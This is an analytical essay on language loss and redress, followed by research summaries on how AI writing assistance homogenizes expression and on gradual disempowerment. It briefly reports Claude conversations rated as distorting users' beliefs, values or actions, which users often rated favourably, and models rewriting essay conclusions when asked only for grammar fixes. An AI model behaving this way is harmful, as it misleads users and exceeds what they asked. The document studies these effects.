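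Courts have decided only two more claims of this kind, according to Allens' *Federal Court delivers record cultural loss award in landmark native title compensation* (2026). One concerned the McArthur River mine in the Northern Territory. The other, decided in May 2026, concerned iron ore mines that the company Fortescue built in Western Australia without the Yindjibarndi people's agreement. The Australian broadcaster SBS reports that the Federal Court awarded the Yindjibarndi A$150 million for cultural loss and A$100,000 for economic loss.

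*‘Unsatisfactory in context of what has been lost’* (McNamara, 2026) reports that the cultural award was for mining that had destroyed 124 spiritually significant sites, displaced artefacts from another 116 and damaged sacred songlines, the paths across the land that people remember through song. The Yindjibarndi had asked for A$1 billion for cultural loss, and the state and Fortescue had argued for A$5 million to A$10 million. Judges have few earlier awards to help them decide between such figures.

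The amount may still change. The Yindjibarndi have appealed, and so has the state, which wants clearer law for future cases (Xinhua, *West Australian gov't to appeal Aboriginal compensation ruling against mining giant Fortescue*, 2026). Fortescue has since appealed too (McNamara, *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court’s native title compensation ruling*, 2026).

These awards go to people who have kept a connection with the land. To hold native title, a group has to show that it has kept following its traditional laws and customs since Britain claimed sovereignty. The Yorta Yorta people of southeastern Australia lost their claim in the High Court in 2002 because a judge had found that their ancestors stopped in the nineteenth century. The more thoroughly settlers had broken up a people's way of life, the less its descendants could claim. Herstein's account has the same awkward result,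 because once a people has lost its sense of belonging, there may be no one left to harm.

### Whether an old injustice can lapse

Claims can also weaken because circumstances change. Jeremy Waldron, who defended mixing ideas and customs from many cultures, argued in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992) that the continuing effects of an unjust act can later become just. In his main example, as Meyer describes it, one group wrongly starts using another group's waterhole. Then an ecological disaster leaves both groups in desperate need of the same water. Justice now requires the owners to share it, even with the people who wronged them, so the intruders no longer do wrong by drinking there.

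Waldron also thinks that rights to land are strong partly because people's plans and ways of life depend on it. If the original owners live elsewhere long enough and build their lives around other things, this reason for giving the land back becomes weaker.

The same reasoning could apply to a language. Suppose that in 1900 a government forced a people's children into English-speaking schools. The parents had a strong claim to schools in their own language, because they lived their lives in it. But their great-grandchildren speak English, and replacing every English lesson with one in a language they can't understand would only harm them.

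But the waterhole example depends on extreme need and on a disaster outside the intruders' control, and Meyer doubts that many real injustices meet these conditions. When a government has suppressed a language, the main change is that the children now speak English, as the government intended. It would be very odd if the government stopped owing redress because its policy worked. The descendants' need for English rules out forcing them back into the old language, but it still allows paying for teachers, recordings and voluntary lessons, which are the kinds of things the Canadian trust can fund.

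Song applies Waldron's thesis to structural linguistic injustice, focusing on people's dignity. Even if everyone now speaks the dominant language, others may still treat some of them as inauthentic speakers, as French people treated the Martinicans Fanon described. The old ranking of groups may also persist, and people with a history of being mistreated may reasonably distrust a promise of equal respect. While these conditions continue, it is hard to argue that the injustice is over.

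Meyer adds that the living can still owe something to the dead even when no descendant has a claim to compensation. In Meyer's view, a duty can outlast the person it is owed to, as a promise does, so the living may have a duty to see that victims of injustice get the reputation they deserve. A government could do this by publicly acknowledging what its schools did to children, even if none of their descendants miss the language.

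### When no one did anything wrong

Suppose two women in Toronto speak only English and live equally well. Teachers beat one woman's great-grandfather until he stopped speaking his language, while the other woman's great-grandparents gave theirs up freely, as the Finnish families did. The beatings may give the first woman's family a claim against the government, but both women are equally unable to read the family letters they have.

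In real life the first woman might well be worse off. Violence at school can make people worse parents, and their children can suffer for it. But that harm comes from the violence, and could have happened even if the family had kept its language.

An account based on wrongdoing therefore explains well who owes what to whom, but it can't explain what is bad about losing a language. Blake calls a freely chosen loss tragic, and since such a loss involves no injustice, something else must make it tragic. How bad a forced loss is also depends partly on the value of what people lost. If officials had forced families to give up something worthless, the force would still have been wrong, but a trust fund to bring it back would make no sense.

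Song's account covers some losses without a culprit, but only where a ranking of languages puts one group at risk of serious harm. The Finnish families could have kept speaking Swedish without penalty, but their children still grew up with less of it. Anyone who thinks something bad happened in those homes has to point to what earlier speakers hoped for, what the children missed, or the value of the Swedish the families no longer spoke.

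## How AI assistance makes writing and expression more alike

Most people who accept an AI system's suggestions when they write do so by choice, like the Finnish families who took up Finnish, and the result is often clearer than what they would have written alone. But when many people take suggestions from the same few systems, their writing may become more alike. Researchers call this homogenization, a fall in the variety of expression, ideas or customs across a population.

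Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that prediction favours common wording, and that the text the models learn from overrepresents English speakers and people in richer countries. If this is right, people who write with AI will move towards the habits of those groups rather than towards an average of everyone.

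Early experiments found that people's writing became more alike when they had help from a model. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises one by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. In another, Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays were less varied as a group when people wrote them with a model.

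### Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested whether AI makes people from different cultures write alike. The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had always lived in the country where they were born. Each person wrote at least 50 words on a favourite food, a favourite festival or holiday and a favourite public figure, and then an email asking for leave. Sixty-five of them, chosen at random, saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o in grey as they typed and could press a key to accept them.

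Indian participants finished 35 percent faster with the AI suggestions, and Americans finished 30 percent faster. On average, about half the text of the Indian essays and 42 percent of the text of the American ones came from the model.

The researchers compared essays using software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, so that similar texts get similar lists. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same subject was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. This rise of 0.44 standard deviations is a small to moderate effect. Essays also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations in India and 0.33 in the United States.

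AI shifted Indian writers' essays more than Americans'. When only the Indians had AI, their essays came 0.22 standard deviations closer to what Americans wrote without it. When only the Americans had it, their essays came 0.12 standard deviations closer to what Indians wrote without it.

The researchers also trained a simple program to guess which country a writer came from. It was right 90.6 percent of the time for essays written without AI and 83.5 percent for essays written with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, not much better than chance. People don't usually mention festivals or food when they ask for leave, so the program must have relied on subtler habits, which the AI's suggestions had weakened. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, since the suggestions did not significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indian essays.

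One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described how the family worshipped the goddess Laxmi, lit earthen lamps and honoured cows. Another, who used AI, wrote about lights, sweets, new clothes, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth." An essay on biryani written without AI mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while one written with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices." Nothing in the AI-assisted essays is false, but much of what the Diwali essay says would also be true of Christmas.

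There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people said they liked. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. Indian participants chose sushi in three essays written with AI and in none written without it. The first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but about the same share of Indians wrote about Christmas with AI (5 of 36) as without it (3 of 24).

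The study is small, and its statistics probably overstate the certainty of its results. Each essay appears in dozens of comparisons, so the thousands of similarity scores are not independent. Participants also earned two dollars for four short pieces, so they had little reason to reject an adequate suggested phrase, whereas someone writing to a grandmother about Diwali might be more careful.

The suggestions also increased the variety of words within each Indian essay to the American level. A person's writing can therefore use a wider variety of words while becoming harder to distinguish from other people's.

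### Essays that models write or edit

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 native English speakers in the United States each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers picked 55 of them at random and let them use an LLM however they liked. Of these, 28 either didn't use it or used it lightly, mostly to look things up or get advice, and 27 had it write much of the essay.

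The light users wrote essays much like those of people who had no AI. The heavy users wrote essays that resembled one another and differed from everyone else's. They used about half as many pronouns, relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and were 69 percent more likely to take no side on the question.

Heavy users of AI rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written without help. This is close to an unfelt loss, although they did notice that something was missing, at least when asked in a questionnaire.

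However, the researchers randomized only who could use the model, and participants decided how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let the model write for them. That could explain some of the neutral essays even if the model changed nobody's position.

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment, with 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave three models the same first drafts and comments, then compared their revisions with the students'. The students had made modest changes, in many different directions. The models made larger changes and moved nearly all the essays in the same direction, giving them a style and content that no student's essay had.

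This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." Claude Haiku changed the conclusion to say that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently," which is more hopeful. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to expand another essay, it dropped the essay's reference to the film *Back to the Future*.

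The models were small and cheap, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Claude Haiku changed the essays least. Nobody checked the edits, though a student who cared about the conclusion might well have put it back. The experiment shows what happens if people accept whatever a model returns, which not everyone does.

Some professionals seem to accept a great deal of what AI writes. Detection software classed 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, as AI-generated, although the conference forbids such reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues took about 9,000 papers that each had one such review and one written by a person. The AI-generated reviews were more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work, while human reviewers commented more on whether the paper was clear and relevant. The AI-generated reviews also gave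 slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. Peer review is a custom as well as a kind of writing, and in this case using AI to draft reviews went together with a change in what reviewers appear to value.

### Ideas that models leave out

A person who asks a model for ideas can use only the ones it offers. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied which ideas models offer by examining the models' answers, but they didn't examine anyone's writing.

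The researchers asked 29 models for a one-sentence solution to the climate crisis, using 64 wordings of the question and repeating each 50 times. They sorted the 105,600 answers, including some from extra runs in which models brainstormed first, into 48 topics. They then compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that had also gone through post-training, which turns them into helpful assistants.

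Post-training made the answers less varied, and those from larger models varied even less. The odds that a large post-trained model would mention renewable energy were about 45 times the odds for a smaller base model. Political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power came up less often after post-training, though some newer commercial models mentioned nuclear power frequently. When asked about poverty and homelessness, post-trained models favoured universal basic income and retraining, and rarely mentioned reforms affecting landlords or pensions.

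A model asked for the best solution in one sentence might reasonably give the same answer every time. Peter and colleagues accept that some narrowing is desirable, because post-training also removes toxic and inaccurate answers. But a model that recommends solar panels to millions of people might narrow a country's debate, whereas one adviser who always recommends them has little effect. None of those people can tell from one sensible answer that everyone else received it too, or what the base model would have suggested.

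Some of the variety can be recovered. A model trained specifically on climate questions kept more of the base models' range, and asking models to brainstorm first helped a little.

### From writing into speech

When a word that AI uses often becomes more common in writing, this may show only that people are pasting in AI text. A similar rise in unscripted speech is better evidence that people's own language has changed.

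Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, using software to select those in which people were speaking spontaneously. For each word that ChatGPT overuses, they found a combination of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used it to estimate how common the word would have been without ChatGPT. Thirteen to eighteen months after the release, speakers used "delve" in about 44 percent more science and technology episodes than expected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the increase was clear for only 13.

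"Delve" later fell to about 15 percent below its expected level, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed elevated. By then many people had heard that "delve" was a sign of AI writing, so they may have avoided it and kept using the other words without noticing. But newer models also use "delve" less, which could explain some of the fall.

The researchers tested the cause directly in an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for an object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. So people pick up words from a chatbot, at least for a few minutes, but the experiment can't show how long the habit lasts.

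Another study of unscripted English, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), found a moderate rise in AI-associated words but could not establish the cause. Some of these words may already have been spreading, in which case AI would have sped up an existing change. Evidence from other languages agrees with the podcast evidence but is less direct. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words GPT-4.1 overuses became more common in news writing, while comparable words did not. However, journalists may have written some of those articles with AI.

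In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) examined real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that users adapted to ChatGPT's style about as much as people adapt to each other. ChatGPT adapted to its users far more than a person would.

AI assistance is new in that so many people are talking to the same partner. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) explains this with Mufwene's account of language, in which speakers take words and habits from a pool that other speakers supply. Ordinarily, each person in the pool talks a little differently, but a language model combines the usage of a whole population, alters it, and sends the result back to a very large audience. Still, a few dozen words are a tiny part of English, and these studies show nothing close to what Smith Galer's family lost when it stopped speaking Emilian.

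Sourati and colleagues also cite research in which people softened their accents or spoke in a more socially desirable way when talking to voice assistants. Someone who does this only to make a machine understand an instruction loses very little, but a child who talks to an assistant every day might carry the habit into other conversations.

The evidence on customs is much thinner. Agarwal and colleagues measured how people wrote about Diwali, not how they celebrated it. Sourati and colleagues worry about losing ways of reasoning. As an example of what might disappear, they mention that children of the Menominee, a Native American people, often group animals by how they live together, while European American children tend to group them by biological kind. They do not claim that AI has changed how Menominee children think. They also note a lack of studies that follow people over many years,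 the kind most needed to tell whether a custom is fading.

### When the effect is small or welcome

The effect depends heavily on how people use AI, as Abdulhai's light users show. Many students seem to be light users too. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial at Middlebury College in which some of the 211 students could use ChatGPT while they studied a new topic and wrote about it. Of the students with access, 56 percent asked it to explain concepts and 29 percent had it draft their answers.

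AI can also make some aspects of writing more varied. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared six structural features of 6,875 essays written with and without AI. AI improved the essays' quality and made some features more uniform, but it made the essays vary more in how many perspectives they considered. Depth of argument became more uniform or more varied depending on how specific the instructions to the AI were.

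Whether sameness is bad depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) divides requests into eight kinds. Everyone who asks which Spanish-speaking country is the largest should get the same answer, though they might like different explanations. But people who ask for a metaphor about time probably don't all want a river, which is what several models tend to give them. When the researchers told the models what kind of variety the task called for, the metaphors varied much more. Some homogenization therefore comes from default settings that companies or users could change.

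Many writers also want to sound more like everyone else. A nurse from Kerala who applies for a job in Leeds may be glad if nothing in her letter shows where she learned English. Like the Dahalo father's sons, she gains from using the form the people around her expect. It would be odd to expect her to keep regional features in her English for her readers' benefit.

Other writers keep a style unlike AI's. In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025) followed 2,100 people who had posted on the chat platform Discord both before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared how well a recent language model and one trained only on older text could predict each person's writing. If the recent model's advantage grew over time, they treated that as a sign of AI-like style. About 18 percent of the writers became more AI-like, and 21 percent kept or strengthened a style unlike AI's. The largest group,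 41 percent, wrote more about AI but changed their style only moderately.

On average, writing moved towards AI style in early 2023, by 23 percent on Discord and 15 percent in computer science papers. Its similarity to AI style later fell from its peak by 18 percent on Discord and 12 percent in the papers, which would put it almost back where it started. Doshi and Li think people began to avoid phrases that readers associated with AI. That is plausible, but the study did not control who used AI, and the fall may instead have come from newer assistants writing less like the early ones.

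Most of this research may be out of date in another way. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most experiments, a person is in charge of the writing and an AI system helps. Increasingly, the system does most of the writing and a person contributes at one stage. If heavy users in 2026 resemble those in Abdulhai's experiment, studies of autocomplete suggestions will understate the effect.

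### A model of linguistic monoculture

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show where repeated use of AI leads. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) study this question mathematically in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. They use "linguistic monoculture" to mean a fall in the variety of wording, syntax and style across writers who rely on shared AI models.

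They describe a style by how often a writer uses each of a set of features, such as particular words or ways of building a sentence. Each writer has a preferred style, r, and the AI has a style of its own, q. The pressure to conform, λ, runs from 0 to 1 and covers anything that rewards writing like the AI, such as readers who find its style clearer. Each time writers use the AI, they move part of the way towards a mixture of the two styles. If r, q and λ stay the same, their writing eventually settles at:

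(1 − λ)r + λq

When λ is 0, people keep writing as they prefer, and when λ is 1, they end up writing exactly like the AI. How quickly they adapt affects only how soon they settle into their final style.

If two writers face the same pressure, the difference between their writing shrinks to 1 − λ times what it would have been. When λ is 0.8, their writing differs only a fifth as much as it would if each wrote the way they prefer, even though neither has changed their mind about how to write.

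Companies also train new AI models on text that people wrote with the help of earlier ones. In this account, if everyone faces the same pressure, this feedback changes the style that writers converge on but leaves them no more alike than they would be without it. The AI's style moves to an average of the writers' preferred styles, weighted by each writer's share of the new training text. A small group therefore has little influence on that style, though its members may have to move furthest to reach it.

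### When personalised models keep variety

A personalised AI model learns partly from the person who uses it. Thejaswi and colleagues call the degree of personalisation ρ. At 0, the AI learns equally from everyone's writing, and at 1 it learns only from its own user's. If all writers face the same pressure, the share of their differences that survives is:

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

When λ is 0.8, a fifth of the difference survives without personalisation and a third survives when ρ is 0.5. All of it survives when ρ is 1, because the AI has learned to write as its user prefers and the user has nothing to conform to. Similarly, in simulations of 100 writers, final variety rose from about 0.057 with no personalisation to 0.171 with full personalisation, on the researchers' scale.

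Personalisation works here because the AI can learn from each writer's settled preferences. A child who is learning to write with an AI assistant may not have the settled preferences of an adult who has written letters for thirty years, and the assistant would then have little to preserve except what the child had learned from it.

### Why sensible writers conform too much

Thejaswi and colleagues also ask how much pressure writers would choose to give in to. They assume that three things matter to a writer:

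- b is the reward for writing like the AI, for example because readers find the result clear and polished.
- c is the cost of departing from one's own preferred style.
- θ is the value of sounding different from other writers.

If these are the same for everyone, the level of conformity that is best for each writer individually is:

λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

The level that would be best for the writers as a whole is:

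λ = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

(If the top line of either formula is negative, the best level is zero.)

θ counts twice in the second formula because a difference between two people belongs to both of them. If Priya writes in an unusual way, she stands out from Tom, but Tom also stands out from Priya. When she decides how far to conform, she considers what she would lose and ignores what he would.

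Suppose that b is 7, c is 1 and θ is 3. Each writer does best with λ at 4/5, or 0.8, but all of them would be better off if everyone chose 1/2. They keep a fifth of their distinctiveness when they should keep half. Thejaswi and colleagues call the resulting loss the price of monoculture, which is the variety under the best arrangement divided by the variety that people actually end up with. Their measure of variety uses squared distances, so in this example the price is:

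(0.5 / 0.2)² = 6.25

No one in the example has made a mistake. A writer who held out alone would give up the rewards of conforming, and some distinctiveness would still be lost because the other writers would sound much the same. A family that kept speaking Ubykh after its neighbours had stopped would have been in a similar position.

If θ is zero, the price is 1, and people conform exactly as much as they should. The researchers regard this as harmless standardization. But the price has no upper limit across all cases, and it can become very large when people value being distinctive far more than writing in their own preferred style.

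The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that writers benefit when other people sound different from them. This seems true of novelists and much less true of people who write insurance claims. The simple formulas also assume that each writer's differences from the AI are unrelated to other writers' differences, but people from the same region tend to share habits. Nobody has measured b, c or θ in real writers, so the account explains how a population could conform too much but isn't evidence that any population does.

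If people who grow up with AI stop caring whether they sound distinctive, θ falls to zero for them, and the price of monoculture falls to 1 however little variety is left. This is because the price measures the loss to people who value variety. Someone who thinks a range of styles is worth having even if no writer cares about it would need a different measure.

### Three generations of writers

In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, each writer's preferred style stays fixed. The example below is this report's extension of that model, in which each generation inherits its preferred style from the one before.

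Imagine a town where people open 90 percent of their letters with a local greeting. An AI model uses that greeting in half the letters it writes for them and a standard one in the rest. So r is 0.9 and q is 0.5, and suppose that λ is 0.8. The first generation settles at:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

Their children grow up with letters that use the local greeting 58 percent of the time, and take that as normal. The same calculation, with 0.58 in place of 0.9, gives 51.6 percent for these children, and their own children settle at about 50.3 percent.

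| Generation | Use it inherits and prefers | Use it settles at | Change it could notice | Total loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Second | 0.58 | 0.516 | 0.064 | 0.384 |
| Third | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.013 | 0.397 |

In another example of the shifting baseline, the first generation sees the greeting disappear from about a third of its letters. The third generation sees this in only about one letter in a hundred, although the total loss is largest by then.

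A weaker pressure makes the loss harder to notice from the start. With λ at 0.2, use of the greeting falls from 0.9 to 0.82, 0.756 and 0.705 over three generations. The greeting never disappears from more than eight letters in a hundred in a single generation, but if nothing else changes, its use still ends up close to 0.5, after many more generations than under a stronger pressure.

Real generations inherit more than their parents' current habits. They can read old letters, and some will take up the old greeting because their parents dropped it. The formula can't represent this because λ is never negative, which means nobody moves away from the AI's style. Some of the writers in Doshi and Li's study seem to have done so. AI models also change every few months, and q is very unlikely to stay at 0.5 for three generations.

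If the AI learned only from the townspeople's letters, its style would move towards theirs, and the greeting might survive. The example therefore best fits a small community whose letters make up so little of the training text that the AI hardly learns from them.

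## How far language loss is a guide to cultural loss under AI

A town that loses a greeting from its letters stays much the same, but some researchers think people could lose influence over their whole culture just as gradually. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which became the conference paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power. Rulers, employers and artists have usually had to take other people's wishes into account because they needed those people's work, support and attention. If AI becomes a cheaper or better worker, adviser, artist and companion, each person or firm that switches to it will have a sensible reason. Together, these choices would make people less necessary and reduce their influence, without anyone deciding that this should happen.

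### Culture that can spread without people

Kulveit later explained the cultural part of the argument in a talk, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Nobody seems to believe the prophecy today. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroys its believers tends to die out with them. But Kulveit argues that if AI systems pick up ideas from one another's output, an idea could keep spreading even if it were terrible for people.

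So far the examples are trivial. In May 2024 Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, which it had taken from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and soon AI systems were citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue.

One reader replied that Kulveit's argument would apply equally to the Xhosa, since most ideas don't need Xhosa believers to spread, yet there are now more than nine million Xhosa. Another pointed out that the ability of ideas to spread without people gives them no tendency to harm people. Kulveit does show that one safeguard would weaken, but not how much harm would follow. For now, most AI text exists because a person asked for it or hopes other people will read it, so the ideas in it still have to appeal to someone.

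Kulveit expects that losing influence "will probably feel fine", because people would develop a culture that justifies giving the future to AI.

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) describes memetic capture as AI gradually taking over how communities produce, choose, pass on and argue about their culture, until the culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't tell. AI can do this by making a larger share of stories and music, or by deciding which ones reach people. Sahoo is most worried about AI companions, tutors and therapists, because people work out what they value partly by talking to each other.

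According to Sahoo, cultural loss is "self-concealing". People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but someone whose tastes have changed simply wants different things. Sahoo concludes that complaints, boycotts and elections won't catch the problem, and that governments need rules in place beforehand.

The history of language shift supports the first part of this, since great-grandchildren often don't notice what has gone. But it also suggests that noticing isn't enough to prevent the loss. The immigrants' sons whom Nahirny and Fishman described were painfully aware of the old language, and many of them helped to end it. Sahoo's claim is also hard to test, because if people's contentment can be a sign of capture, nothing they say about their own lives could count against the claim.

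To get round this, Sahoo proposes measuring culture directly. One of the measures compares the variety of AI-generated culture with the variety of what people produce:

diversity index = min(1, S_AI / S_base)

Each S is an entropy, a number that is higher when works are spread more evenly over more kinds. Suppose AI output scores 2 and human output scores 4. The index is then 0.5. If people imitate AI until their own output also scores 2, the index rises to 1, its best possible value, even though human output is half as varied by this measure. Sahoo recognises this and says regulators would have to adjust the required minimum. But regulators without a record of how varied culture used to be would have the same shifting baseline as everyone else.

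### What people hand over to a chatbot

Sahoo offers a policy proposal and no new data on people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Two of the researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

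A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives these approximate rates in its summary of the research:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
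| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but rates varied widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort something, compared with under 1 percent of conversations about software. Some people asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and sent the messages unchanged. A few came back and said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

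The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated the potentially distorting conversations more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values, often because the person had expressed regret. But ratings stayed above average when people had taken on false beliefs and seemed to act on them. This is good evidence that people can be pleased with conversations that leave them worse off.

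The study is weaker evidence about how common this is. The researchers saw single conversations and could rarely tell what people did afterwards, and users who leave ratings are not typical. The model's ratings fell within one level of a person's more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Among conversations that users had rated, the share that were worrying rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers could not identify why.

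This method can also show only so much about culture, because Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by a person's own values. Their definition best fits people who had settled values before they started using AI. A child who learned what to care about from an AI tutor, and lived accordingly, might not count as disempowered. Most people who lose a skill would not count either, because the researchers accept that someone with GPS loses no power by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

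### Writers who compare AI with language loss

*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) offers the most direct comparison. Chang uses theories of language shift to examine how AI will affect Hakka, a minority Chinese language in Taiwan, and expects problems whether AI handles Hakka badly or well. If AI works poorly in Hakka, people who would rather use Hakka will switch to a dominant language to get things done. If it works well, it may favour one standard form and wear away the dialects. Chang turns these ideas into eight predictions for other researchers to test.

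Other comparisons are about power. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) traces the dominance of English in AI back to colonial rule, and *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) describes "a new phase of linguistic imperialism". The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat comes closer to the idea of an unfelt loss. In *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here's How to Survive* (2025), he predicts that languages, churches and art forms will disappear as people move their lives online, and that much of this "will seem voluntary".

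None of these writers could show how the great-grandchildren of today's AI users will feel, because ChatGPT is only four years old. The comparison with language loss is an argument by analogy, so its strength depends on how similar the two cases are.

### What people get in exchange

A child who grows up speaking English instead of Emilian learns a complete language from other people. Someone who writes English with AI keeps the language and can still talk to everyone they could before, so in wording and style, people lose much less by adapting to AI than by changing language.

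Language shift is probably too comforting a precedent if AI takes the place of other people. The descendants of France's Breton-speaking peasants joined the society whose language had displaced theirs, and their own slang and novels then helped to shape French. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people who adapt to AI would gain no such membership and would depend more and more on systems that needed them less.

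Language shift and AI use also differ in who benefits. Families who learn English gain access to work and schools, and nobody owns the language. AI users benefit too, at least by finishing work faster, but so do the companies that own the models. A company can change how its model writes or stop offering it, whereas nobody could take Swahili away from the Dahalo father's sons.

### Who is left to compare with

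A family in Sweden that has lost its Arabic can still compare itself with people who speak it. People who want to know what AI has changed may not find a group that AI hasn't affected. Robbins and Blundell (2025) argue in *Losing Our Voice?* that nobody can escape the effects of AI by refusing to use it. Readers distrust writing when they can't tell who wrote it, and people may write less when AI sets a standard they can't match. Mahadevan, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), tries to avoid em dashes so that nobody will think a machine produced his writing. AI has changed his style even where he writes every word himself.

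However, an enormous amount of writing survives from before 2022. Abdulhai and colleagues used student essays from 2021 to study how models change a draft. Families had no comparable record of how they spoke Emilian at dinner.

It is less certain that such records let people go back. The Baldwins used documents to bring Myaamia into their home, which suggests that someone could revive an old letter-writing style quite easily. Customs are harder to revive. One reader of *Is there a looming cultural omnicide*, a forum post about the internet, AI and Indigenous cultures, suggested that communities make recordings so that people can bring their culture back later. Another answered that the result "would just be cosplay and reenactment". Both exaggerate a little. The people who started Riddu Riđđu were doing more than dressing up, but it doesn't recreate the coastal Sámi life of 1930.

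For small languages, AI can also damage the records. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that when Kenneth Wehr, a German, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia, he began by deleting almost everything in it because he thought it could not survive otherwise. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that 40 to 60 percent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Models learn from Wikipedia, so errors can reappear in the next model's translations and then spread to more articles. A descendant who wanted to learn one of these languages might have trouble telling which sentences a speaker wrote.

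### Speed and pressure

Language shift takes generations, while the use of "delve" in podcasts rose and fell within about two years. Fast change should be easier to notice because the people living through it remember how things were. Anyone over thirty can compare today's emails with those they wrote as a student. But fast change leaves less time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could produce and spread new ideas faster than communities learn which ones are harmful.

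The pressure to write with AI is closer to what the Korean parents in Hawaii felt about English than to being made to wear a wooden token. Kelly Webb-Davies, in *The Tower of B[A.I.]bel is a Flawed Building*, writes that people whose English differs from the standard may be thought unprofessional if they write without AI and accused of cheating if they use it. This is coercion on Roche's broad definition, and where readers' judgments amount to discrimination, a resulting loss would be unjust on Blake's view too.

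Older coercion also affects what AI produces. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) argues that by extending a single standard language to the whole population, above all through compulsory schooling, states created much of the standard text from which today's models learn. Nobody is punishing the writer when an assistant corrects a dialect word, but the correction partly reflects what earlier schools punished.

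### AI tools for small languages

One can reasonably argue that AI will help small languages more than it harms them. If reliable translation let a Dahalo speaker deal with an employer or a clinic in Dahalo, the economic pressure Mufwene describes would be weaker. Translation could also help people like Song's imaginary Japanese woman in Brussels follow the conversation at dinner.

The same tools could make the language less necessary, though. A grandson who can understand his grandmother through his phone has less reason to learn her language. *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages*, published in 2024, warned that young people would have less and less incentive to learn their forebears' languages, because the best models then worked well in only eight to ten languages. Models have improved greatly since, but Chang points out that a list of supported languages doesn't show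 whether people can use a model in those languages, since it may spell words inconsistently or mix in words from the dominant language.

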